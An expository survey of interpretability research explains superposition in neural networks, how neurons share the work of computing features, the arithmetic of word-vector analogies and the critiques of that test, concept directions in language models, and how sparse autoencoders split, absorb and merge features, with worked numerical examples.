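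Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer of each model has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to score that token as a possible next word. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/width.

They also fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/width^a, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a = 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from the published relation between loss and number of parameters. Both are close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts. With a = 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 percent of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with 50 percent for a = 1.

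The two measurements support the explanation to different degrees. The overlaps are between the vectors for tokens, which Liu and colleagues treat as the model's basic features. In a few thousand dimensions, 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/width. The measurement therefore shows that the token vectors are well spread out, but not that training has arranged them especially well. It also doesn't directly measure overlap between more abstract features in the middle layers, such as "this is French".

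The exponents cover the whole model, and wider models usually also have more layers, which reduce the loss too. Liu and colleagues assume that the two effects are roughly balanced and shrink at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/width from the averaging of noise, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. Strong superposition should therefore give an exponent near 1, but other causes could too. A more direct test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its size the same. Liu and colleagues varied superposition this way only in the toy model, where more of it gave a lower loss.

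### Computing with shared neurons

The networks so far only store features and return them, but a language model also has to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that had to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which could now be negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons for each input, so a network with 100 inputs and 40 neurons could handle only 20 of them. When the inputs were sparse, the network handled more features than it had neurons because features shared neurons.

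One of its methods uses unequal weights. For instance, a neuron reads input p with weight 2 and input q with weight −½, then writes to the output for p with weight ½ and to the output for q with weight 2. If q is −1, the neuron's value is ½, and it adds the correct 1 to the output for q and an error of only ¼ to the output for p. If p is 1, the neuron's value is 2, and it adds the correct 1 to the output for p but an error of 4 to the output for q. Most of the interference therefore falls on q, and the network uses part of a second neuron to suppress it. That neuron responds to p and pushes the output for q below 0, so the final ReLU sets it to 0.

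Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for a more general pattern in networks trained on logic. One of their networks had 16 on/off inputs, x0 to x15, a layer of 16 neurons and a single output. The correct output was "true" whenever both members of at least one of these pairs were on:

(x3, x11), (x9, x13), (x2, x6), (x0, x4), (x5, x12), (x7, x15), (x8, x10), (x1, x14)

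A single neuron can detect a pair such as x3 and x11 by computing ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Eight of the sixteen neurons would be enough for the whole formula.

The trained network uses a different solution, in which several neurons detect each pair and most neurons help detect several pairs. Inputs x3 and x11 both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons has a negative bias that serves as the −1, so it responds much more to both inputs together than to either alone. Adler and colleagues call this set the *code* for the pair. The code for x9 and x13 is the set 0, 6, 8 and 14, which shares neurons 0 and 6 with the first. Adler and colleagues call the scheme *feature channel coding* because the inputs in a pair feed into the same set of neurons, and each neuron in the set does the same computation.

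A single neuron in this network is ambiguous. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, including (x3, x11) and (x0, x4), so it also responds to x3 and x4, which are not a pair. But x3 and x4 share only neurons 0 and 4, while x3 and x11 share six neurons, so the correct pair produces a much stronger total signal.

Other neurons push the output away from "true". Neuron 3 has positive weights for both x3 and x4 and a negative weight to the output, so when both inputs are on, it cancels much of the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. When x3 and x11 are on, neuron 3 barely activates because its weights for them have opposite signs.

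This is a combinatorial code in which neurons combine to represent a feature, one of the two possible readings of Bricken's remark. It also shows how the combination can compute something as well as store it. Because the pattern is visible in the weights, Adler and colleagues could recover formulas of this type without running the network. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weights were most similar. If the network had been trained on enough data to learn its formula well, this almost always identified all the pairs. The method requires knowing that every input belongs to exactly one pair, which a researcher studying a language model would not know.

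The codes overlap even though the network had twice as many neurons as it needed. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more solutions with overlapping codes than without, so training is more likely to find one. They haven't proved this, but the example shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has more neurons than it needs.

Adler and colleagues also tested what happens when a network runs out of room for codes. These networks had 32 inputs, and each clause of the formula required four particular inputs to be on. Errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons, which can be explained by counting the positive weights. With 32 neurons, about 16 have a positive weight to the output, and each of those has a positive weight for about half of the 32 inputs, giving 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. A clause uses four of them on each neuron in its code,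 so 32 clauses can have codes of only two neurons each. In the trained networks, errors appeared when the average code fell to about that size or slightly below, and the networks learned no other method. Adler and colleagues say that these networks do not really achieve superposition, since they never handled many more clauses than they had neurons without making errors.

### Finding four ones in a row

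Adler and colleagues also trained a network on a task closer to vision. The network had 128 inputs, 128 neurons and one output, and it classified strings of 128 zeros and ones by whether they contained four consecutive ones. Nearly every string had exactly six ones, all within a stretch of eight positions, so counting the ones wasn't enough. After 10,000 training examples, the network classified 99 percent of new strings correctly.

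A run of four can start at 125 positions. For each position, Adler and colleagues defined the code as the set of neurons with a positive weight to the output and positive weights on all four inputs of the run. In the network they examined most closely, codes had about 13 neurons on average, and a pair of codes shared about two. The codes used only 70 neurons in total, so each neuron belonged to about 23 codes on average. All 70 had a negative bias, as expected of neurons that detect several inputs together.

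To test whether the codes mean anything, they tried to locate the runs from the activity of these neurons alone. Their rule reported a run at a position if every neuron in its code was active enough, with an allowance for interference. Across 50 trained networks, each tested on 2,000 strings, the rule gave exactly the right set of positions for an average of 82.6 percent of strings. The networks had been trained only to answer yes or no, without being given the positions.

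That figure includes strings without a run, for which the right answer is an empty set, and the rule got 93.2 percent of those right. If half of the strings had no run, as the design intended, the rule found the exact positions for about 72 percent of the strings with a run. Many of its mistakes were small, such as reporting only one of two overlapping runs.

As a yes-or-no test, the rule was less accurate than the network. It wrongly detected a run in 6.8 percent of strings that had none and missed 7.7 percent of strings that had one, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 percent for the network. The codes therefore capture most, but not all, of the computation. The rule leaves out the neurons that count against a "true" answer, which probably explains some of the difference.

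### How many neurons a computation needs

Training may fail to find the most efficient code, so some researchers have asked what the best possible network could do. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must detect whether both features are on in every pair of m on/off features, when only a few features are on at once. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair.

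Their alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of features and has it compute the sum of those features minus 1, followed by a ReLU. A readout detects whether features p and q are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If only p and q are on, each neuron outputs 1, so the readout is also 1. If only q and another feature r are on, the neurons that are also connected to r still output 1, and the rest output 0. If one of the 20 neurons is connected to r, the readout is 1/20, or 0.05. Like the codes in the trained logic networks, this spreads each pair over many neurons, so an error in any one of them has little effect on the readout.

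Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within a small error ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. This is stricter than the requirement for the coloured-shape readouts, which only needed a threshold that separates the two cases. A threshold can separate them even when the gap between them is tiny, but the next layer may then be unable to use the feature for further computation.

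The number of neurons this takes depends on whether each feature has its own input. If it does, the number grows only as a power of log m. If the features are already in superposition, the abstract gives a number that grows as m^(2/3), while a theorem in the same paper gives √m, both up to logarithmic factors. Those factors can be large. For separate inputs, the proof sketch gives a number proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², and for 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The constants are unknown and the proof may overestimate the number needed, but the result only establishes how that number grows for very large m. It doesn't show that a network of ordinary size could use fewer neurons than there are pairs.

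Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can detect every pair of features in a wide enough layer with random weights. They take this as evidence that real networks may contain such codes, since training would not have to build them from scratch. A probe that detects "French and plural" in a layer's neurons may therefore be picking up a combination that the layer would have contained without training and that no later layer uses.

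Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the size of networks that compute many features. For a broad class of problems, a network that computes m′ features needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. The parameters have to encode what the network computes, and specifying which m′ pairs to detect, out of all possible pairs, takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons that feeds another layer of n neurons has n² weights, so n must be at least about √(m′ log m′).

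For a million computed features, the minimum is a few thousand neurons, ignoring constants. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* gives an upper bound close to this minimum, with about √m′ × log m′ neurons to compute m′ features in tasks such as detecting pairs. Representing m′ features without computing them can take as few as about log m′ neurons, which is exponentially fewer. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space is therefore a poor guide to how many features a network can compute.

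The minimum is consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose network detects about m²/2 pairs with far fewer than m neurons. Their network detects all pairs, so it doesn't need to store a list of which ones to detect. The readout selects a particular pair, and they do not count the readout's weights. A language model that needs only certain combinations, such as the first names and surnames of real people, has to store a list of them somewhere.

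Both results concern what is possible, but small trained networks that clearly compute more functions than they have neurons have been harder to find. In 2025, Braun and others proposed a candidate that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than that of a network that gets 50 of the functions right and ignores the rest.

In June 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to the network's residual stream, which mixed a little of each input into the others as a side effect of its design. The target outputs therefore effectively included this mixture as well as the 100 ReLUs, and the neurons reduced the error by fitting the mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

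The way errors are scored also affects whether a network learns to share its neurons. Suppose one network gets 50 functions exactly right and makes an error of 1 on each of the other 50, while a second makes an error of 0.75 on all 100. The first has the lower total squared error (50 against 56), but the second has the lower total when errors are raised to the fourth power (32 against 50). Squared error can therefore favor a network that computes only half of the functions over one that shares its neurons among all of them. Later experiments removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power, and the resulting networks appear to share their 50 neurons among all 100 functions.

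## Word vectors: adding and subtracting meanings

In the toy networks, researchers supplied the features. Word vectors are an early case in which networks trained on ordinary text learned features that combine by addition, without anyone specifying them. A *word vector*, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents a word. A word has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a transformer's vector for it changes with the context.

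*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method that became known as word2vec. Its Skip-gram version trains a simple network to predict the words around a given word, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Although the network isn't trained on analogies, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", an example Mikolov had already published with other co-authors.

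Four made-up vectors show the arithmetic:

- man = (4, 1, 0)
- woman = (4, 3, 0)
- king = (4, 1, 5)
- queen = (4, 3, 5)

King − man is (0, 0, 5), and adding this to woman gives (4, 3, 5), which is queen. Woman − man and queen − king are both (0, 2, 0), so the four points form a parallelogram. This is composition in the sense used for the coloured shapes. The vector (0, 2, 0) acts as a feature for "female" and (0, 0, 5) as one for "royal", and either can be present without the other.

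### How the test is scored

Mikolov and his co-authors tested their vectors on 19,544 questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The questions cover fourteen relations, five about meaning (such as countries and their capitals) and nine about grammar (such as plurals). To answer the example question, the program computes woman − man + king and finds the word whose vector has the highest *cosine similarity* to the result. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

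Only an exact match counts, so a synonym is an error. The program also ignores the three words in the question when it looks for the answer.

The best Skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 numbers per word and 6 billion words of training text, scored 65.6 percent. Guessing from the million-word vocabulary would have scored almost nothing. Averaging the difference over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so the difference between a single pair seems to be a noisy estimate of the relation. Some errors are near misses. With "Japan is to sushi" as the example, Mikolov and colleagues got bratwurst for Germany but tapas for France.

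### The excluded words

Suppose the vector for queen is (3, 5, 4) instead of (4, 3, 5). The arithmetic still gives (4, 3, 5), but the nearest word is now king, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 against 0.94 for queen. Queen is the answer only because the test excludes king. Of the other three words, queen is also the most similar to king, so the program would have found it without using man and woman.

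Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that this problem is common in word2vec vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. When he allowed all words as answers, the nearest one was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93 percent of cases and the second word of the example pair ("woman") in another 5 percent. Linzen acknowledges that people wouldn't answer "king" either, but forbidding that answer makes the score weaker evidence about the geometry.

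With the usual exclusions, the method got 60 percent of the questions right. Choosing the word nearest to the starting word, without any arithmetic, got 24 percent overall and 70 percent on the plural questions. Even subtracting the plural offset instead of adding it got 45 percent of the plural questions right. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so these questions may provide little evidence about whether the vectors contain a plural direction.

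Linzen also reversed the questions. If a constant offset leads from singular to plural, subtracting it should lead back equally well, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69 to 17 percent. A constant offset is impossible for this relation, since two cities in the same state would need the same vector. If Chicago + offset = Illinois and Springfield + offset = Illinois, then Chicago = Springfield.

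Some of the original result still holds, because the full arithmetic beat the simpler methods for every relation, though only narrowly for some. Its advantage was greatest for vectors trained on only the two nearest words on either side. The full arithmetic had its lowest overall score on these vectors, 53 percent, but the nearest-word method scored only 11 percent. The vectors with the highest score therefore do not necessarily give the best evidence for consistent offsets. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) cites later work by Fournier and others as showing that word vectors encode regularities as directions beyond what similarity explains, but concludes that the standard test is not a useful way to measure them.

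The parallelogram also doesn't fully explain how people judge analogies. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared its predictions with human ratings of how similar two relations are. The predictions matched the ratings better for some relations than for others, and they argue that part of the mismatch comes from constraints that any vector space imposes.

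### From word counts to parallelograms

The usual explanation starts from how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is

PMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i) P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training word2vec in effect pushes the dot product of two word vectors toward the PMI of the words.

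Now suppose that "beard" occurs six times as often near "king" as near "queen", and also six times as often near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" is common near both "king" and "queen" and rare near both "man" and "woman", so both of its ratios are about 1. If the two ratios are equal for every word c in the vocabulary, taking logarithms gives

PMI(c, king) − PMI(c, queen) = PMI(c, man) − PMI(c, woman)

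If the dot products of word vectors equal PMI, then c · (king − queen) = c · (man − woman) for every word c. If the vectors c span the space, then king − queen = man − woman, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

The argument holds only if the ratios match and the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table, and neither condition holds exactly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) tries to account for the mismatch by treating the pair "king" and "woman" as a paraphrase of the pair "man" and "queen", meaning that the two pairs predict roughly the same surrounding words. It splits the distance between the computed vector and any candidate answer into three kinds of error. In its worked example, the total error is smallest for "queen". The 2021 critique rejects this as an explanation of scores on the test.

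### Attributes that act independently

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, asked what kind of language would make the ratios match. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female and royal. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words occur together by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

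Suppose words that agree on an attribute occur together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and words that disagree occur together 0.5 times as often. King and queen agree on royalty but not on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often. King and woman disagree on both, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Taking the logarithm turns these products into sums with one term per attribute, so a word vector needs only one number per attribute. Changing a word from male to female always changes the same number by the same amount, so the vectors for king, queen, man and woman form an exact parallelogram.

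This also explains why logarithms matter. Vectors fitted to the ratios themselves need an additional number, the product of the two attributes:

| Word | Female | Royal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| king | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| queen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The first two numbers in the last row match queen, but the third should be 1. With the factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the product has less weight in the vectors than the attributes do (0.5 against 0.71), but the result is still nearer to king and woman than to queen. Vectors with too few dimensions to include the product avoid this error, so the analogy can work at first and then fail as dimensions are added. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the ratios.

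The model assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, which is false for any real language. But in simulations with twelve attributes, analogies still worked when only 15 percent of the words remained and the counts were noisy. They also still work after the removal of the pairs they seem to depend on. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table of word pairs. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender, such as king and queen, changes 256 entries, or 0.4 percent. Information about gender remains in how often each member of the pair occurs with all the other words, such as "beard". A similar deletion from the Wikipedia table barely reduced accuracy.

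The theory's main assumption is that attributes are independent, and the matching ratios follow directly from it. The theory therefore predicts that analogies will hold where attributes act separately and be distorted where they interact. Korchinski and his co-authors note that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

### Which patterns training learns first

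A vocabulary has far more words than a word vector has numbers, so word2vec can't reproduce the whole PMI table. It has to settle for an approximation, and the earlier theories did not establish which one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler formula that is accurate when the vectors are small, used one set of vectors where word2vec has two, and weighted word pairs so that very frequent ones would not dominate. The network then tries to match products of vectors to

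M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)))

For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance, M is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). For a pair that never occurs together, the PMI is minus infinity, but M is only −2. A direct least-squares fit to the PMI table wastes much of its capacity on such rare pairs, and fitting M instead avoids this.

The solution consists of the strongest patterns in M. A pattern here is an eigenvector, a list with one number for every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table it accounts for. A vector with 300 numbers stores the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If training starts from very small random vectors, it learns these patterns one after another, each in a time of about

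(1/λ) × ln(λ / s²)

where s is the pattern's initial strength. For s² = 0.0001, a pattern with λ = 2 takes about 5 units of time and one with λ = 1 about 9. The strongest patterns in Wikipedia corresponded to recognisable topics. In experiments, these simplified networks learned in a similar order to word2vec and performed similarly on standard tests.

Together, the two theories explain much of the king example. Independent attributes produce strong patterns in the word counts, and training learns the strongest patterns first. The training theory doesn't rely on features being sparse, and its patterns are at right angles to one another, so word vectors can support analogies without superposition. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-word prediction, the task that language models train on, and also finds concepts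 among the main patterns in the training data.

### Months and years

A follow-up in 2026 used the same table M for concepts that have an order, such as months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. March and May relate to each other roughly as September and November do. A table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors, so each month's vector consists of pairs of the form

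(a cos θ, a sin θ)

where θ is its position in the year, multiplied by 1 in the first pair, 2 in the second, and so on. The first pair has the largest amplitude a and places the months on a circle. Years in history have no such loop, and the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Both predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model.

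Adding a constant offset doesn't work when concepts are arranged in a circle. If January is at 0 degrees on a unit circle, February at 30, and so on, then February − January is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding this to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is at 156 degrees. The nearest month is June, at 150 degrees, instead of August, because the step from July to August points in the opposite direction from the step from January to February. A network can still compute "one month later", but it has to rotate the vector instead of adding a fixed one. Word vectors combine independent yes-or-no attributes by addition, but moving along an ordered concept may need a different operation, even if the vectors come from the same kind of word counts.

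The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained the names of two months. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, and this provides enough information to put the months in order.

### Relation vectors inside language models

Word2vec's arithmetic happens outside the network, after training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same operation inside transformers with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They prompted each model with examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and followed the model's state through its layers. When models named capitals, changed words to upper case or formed the past tense, an important step was often an MLP layer adding a vector to that state. In GPT-2, one such vector turned countries into their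 capitals, such as Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing.

The same vector can't contain the name of every capital, so the model's hidden state must already identify the country. Adding the vector shifts the model from naming that country to naming its capital. Other parts of the network must also infer from the examples that the task is about capitals. The addition is one step in the computation, and Merullo and colleagues claim only that models sometimes use it. Longer chains of recall, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, involve several features and layers.

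Parallelograms also appear among the directions that sparse autoencoders find, but other properties of words can obscure them. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the parallelograms became much clearer once they removed directions such as word length. "Woman" is two letters longer than "man", but "queen" is only one letter longer than "king". If the vectors also encode length, the two vector differences don't match, even if the female direction is the same in both. Subtracting each vector's component along the length direction removes the mismatch. But the choice of what to remove matters, because removing enough directions from noisy data could also make unrelated differences look more alike.

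Similar arithmetic can work on images. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed generated pictures to an image network. The vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball minus the vector for a ball was close to the vector for a pink elephant. They describe this as a local example. Across ten further examples, the sum of two objects' vectors was more similar to the vector for a picture of both than the two objects' vectors were to each other. The same comparison on raw pixels showed no significant effect.

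### How to define a concept direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the idea behind these parallelograms into a definition. They start from the output layer, where the product of the final state x and a token's vector is that token's score. The scores determine the probabilities, so that

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = x · (queen − king)

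The difference between two token vectors is therefore a linear readout of how strongly the model favors one token over the other. Park et al. define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept has a direction if all these differences are positive multiples of one vector. The differences can vary in length, so the word vectors need not form an exact parallelogram.

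An experimenter would add a second direction to the state x to steer the model. Adding it should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leave the choice between the English "king" and the French "roi" unchanged. This steering direction is not generally the same as the readout direction, because it also has to avoid affecting other concepts.

Ordinary angles don't determine how the readout and steering directions are related. Doubling the first number in every token vector and halving the first number in every state would leave all scores and probabilities the same, but it would change the angles between the token vectors. Park and his co-authors therefore choose a measure of angle that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. Under this measure, the readout and steering directions coincide. They estimate this measure by rescaling the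 space so that the token vectors spread out equally in all directions. In tests on LLaMA-2, word pairs for the same concept mostly shared a direction, and most unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles.

### Concepts within concepts

Some concepts can't vary independently the way gender and language can. For example, anything that is a bird is also an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the definition to such cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

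Adding the "animal" vector to a model's state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour birds over mammals. The vector for animal must therefore be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for bird and mammal. Similarly, making an animal more specifically a bird should not change how strongly the state represents "animal", so bird − animal must also be at right angles to animal. For example:

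- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- bird = (2, 1, 0)
- mammal = (2, 0, 1)

The part that bird adds to its parent, (0, 1, 0), is at right angles to the parent's vector. The whole vector for bird is not, since it and the parent both contain (2, 0, 0). A narrower concept is thus composed by adding something new to a broader one. Park and his co-authors reported this pattern in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using WordNet, a database that arranges words into such hierarchies.

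However, right angles of this kind can arise without any hierarchy of meaning. Take 100 unrelated words whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and call their average the "parent". Choose any ten of them and call their average the "child". The product of the two averages is 10 × (1/100) × (1/10) = 0.01, and the product of the parent with itself is also 0.01, so child − parent is exactly at right angles to parent. Park and his co-authors use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but their rescaled space has thousands of dimensions, and unrelated token vectors in it are nearly at right angles. The angle therefore supports their account only to the extent that real categories differ from arbitrary groups of words nested in the same way.

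## Sparse dictionaries: how one feature splits into many

The work on word vectors started from concepts researchers had already named, such as gender and royalty. To look for features without such a list, researchers use a small network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). They train it to rewrite each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it also learns. Each direction belongs to one *latent*, a unit of the SAE. Ideally, every latent would match one feature that the model uses.

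Sparse codes made word vectors easier to interpret well before anyone applied them to transformers. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which participants had to find the word that didn't belong among words with high values on the same vector dimension. Participants found it 46 percent of the time with ordinary compressed vectors and 92 percent with sparse ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

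An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes each latent's activation by taking a weighted sum of x, adding a constant and replacing a negative result with 0. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds the results.

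Suppose an SAE has learned the four directions from the toy stream: French, noun, plural and formal. For the state (7, 1, 2), the weighted sums are 5, 5, 2 and 2.2, where the 2.2 for "formal" comes from interference. If the encoder adds −2.5 to the sum for "formal" and nothing to the others, the activations are 5, 5, 2 and 0. The decoder then computes 5 × French + 5 × noun + 2 × plural, which is exactly (7, 1, 2).

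Training minimises the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error trains the SAE to reproduce x, and the penalty on the activations, weighted by λ, trains it to keep their total low. The squared error is not enough by itself because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reproduce the same vector in many ways. For example, (7, 1, 2) also equals 4.52 × French + 5.36 × noun + 1.2 × plural + 1 × formal. This has no error either, but its activations add up to 12.08 instead of 12, so the version with three active latents has the lower penalty. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a Top-K rule, which keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to 0.

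The loss does not depend on what the model does with x, so an SAE can reach a low loss with latents that describe the activations well but do not match the variables that later layers use.

### The first splits

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful method for recovering sparse vectors might find features that the transformer could not access.

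Their clearest example of splitting involves Base64, a format that writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for Base64, one with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters in Base64 strings and another to digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent predicted digits much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, which normally merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The third latent, which was harder to explain, responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", Base64 for six spaces. It detected strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for.

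Bricken's later example of a bird latent that splits into raven and eagle latents can show why a larger dictionary splits features. Suppose the model represents a raven as (5, 1) and an eagle as (5, −1). A single bird latent with direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (5, 0), with a squared error of 1 for each. Two latents, one for each bird, reconstruct both exactly, with still only one active at a time. But the model may not have separate raven and eagle features, and may instead have a bird feature and a dark-feathers feature whose strength is 1 for ravens and −1 for eagles. The two latents would fit equally well in either case.

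Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. They found some support for this in a second transformer, trained from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, the splits did not form a simple tree, because some latents in the larger dictionaries combined parts of several latents in smaller ones. The paper left open whether models consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

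### Splitting, absorption and composite latents

Later researchers distinguished three ways in which a dictionary can depart from one latent per feature:

| Effect | Latents one might expect | Latents the SAE learns |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Base64" | "Base64 letters", "Base64 digits", "Base64 text" |
| Absorption | "starts with S", "short" | "starts with S, except *short*", "*short*, including its S" |
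| Composition | "red", "triangle" | "red triangle" |

Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A researcher who wants to detect the letter can use both latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model and found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the general latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction.

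The model used this contribution. Chanin and colleagues found that switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. If they removed the S component from the latent's direction beforehand, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A latent that seems to detect bias or deception could have similar gaps, and the examples on which it fires would not reveal them.

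Sparsity favours absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let "starts with S" be (1, 0) and let (0, 1) stand for whatever else distinguishes "short", so that the model represents "short" as (1, 1). With a separate latent for each direction, two latents are active and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing towards (1, 1) reproduces the vector with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ, and the error is zero in both cases. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both the penalty and the Top-K rule favour this kind of merging when reconstruction is equally good. Under Top-K, merging frees a place among the k active latents, which the SAE can use to reproduce something else.

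Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles to one another, each with a strength of 1 when active. One was active on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features could appear only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rare feature's latent took over the common feature's direction.

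Composite latents can arise even when neither feature implies the other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs a single active latent. As with "short", the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ if the two directions are at right angles and both strengths are 1.

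SAE researchers call this "feature composition", but it is the opposite of what Olah means by composition, because composite latents replace separate parts for colour and shape with a local code for whole objects. A researcher who saw only the nine latents might conclude that the network has no feature for blue. Unlike absorption, composition requires extra latents, and as in Thorpe's local code, their number multiplies with every new property. A dictionary of limited size can therefore include composite latents only for common combinations.

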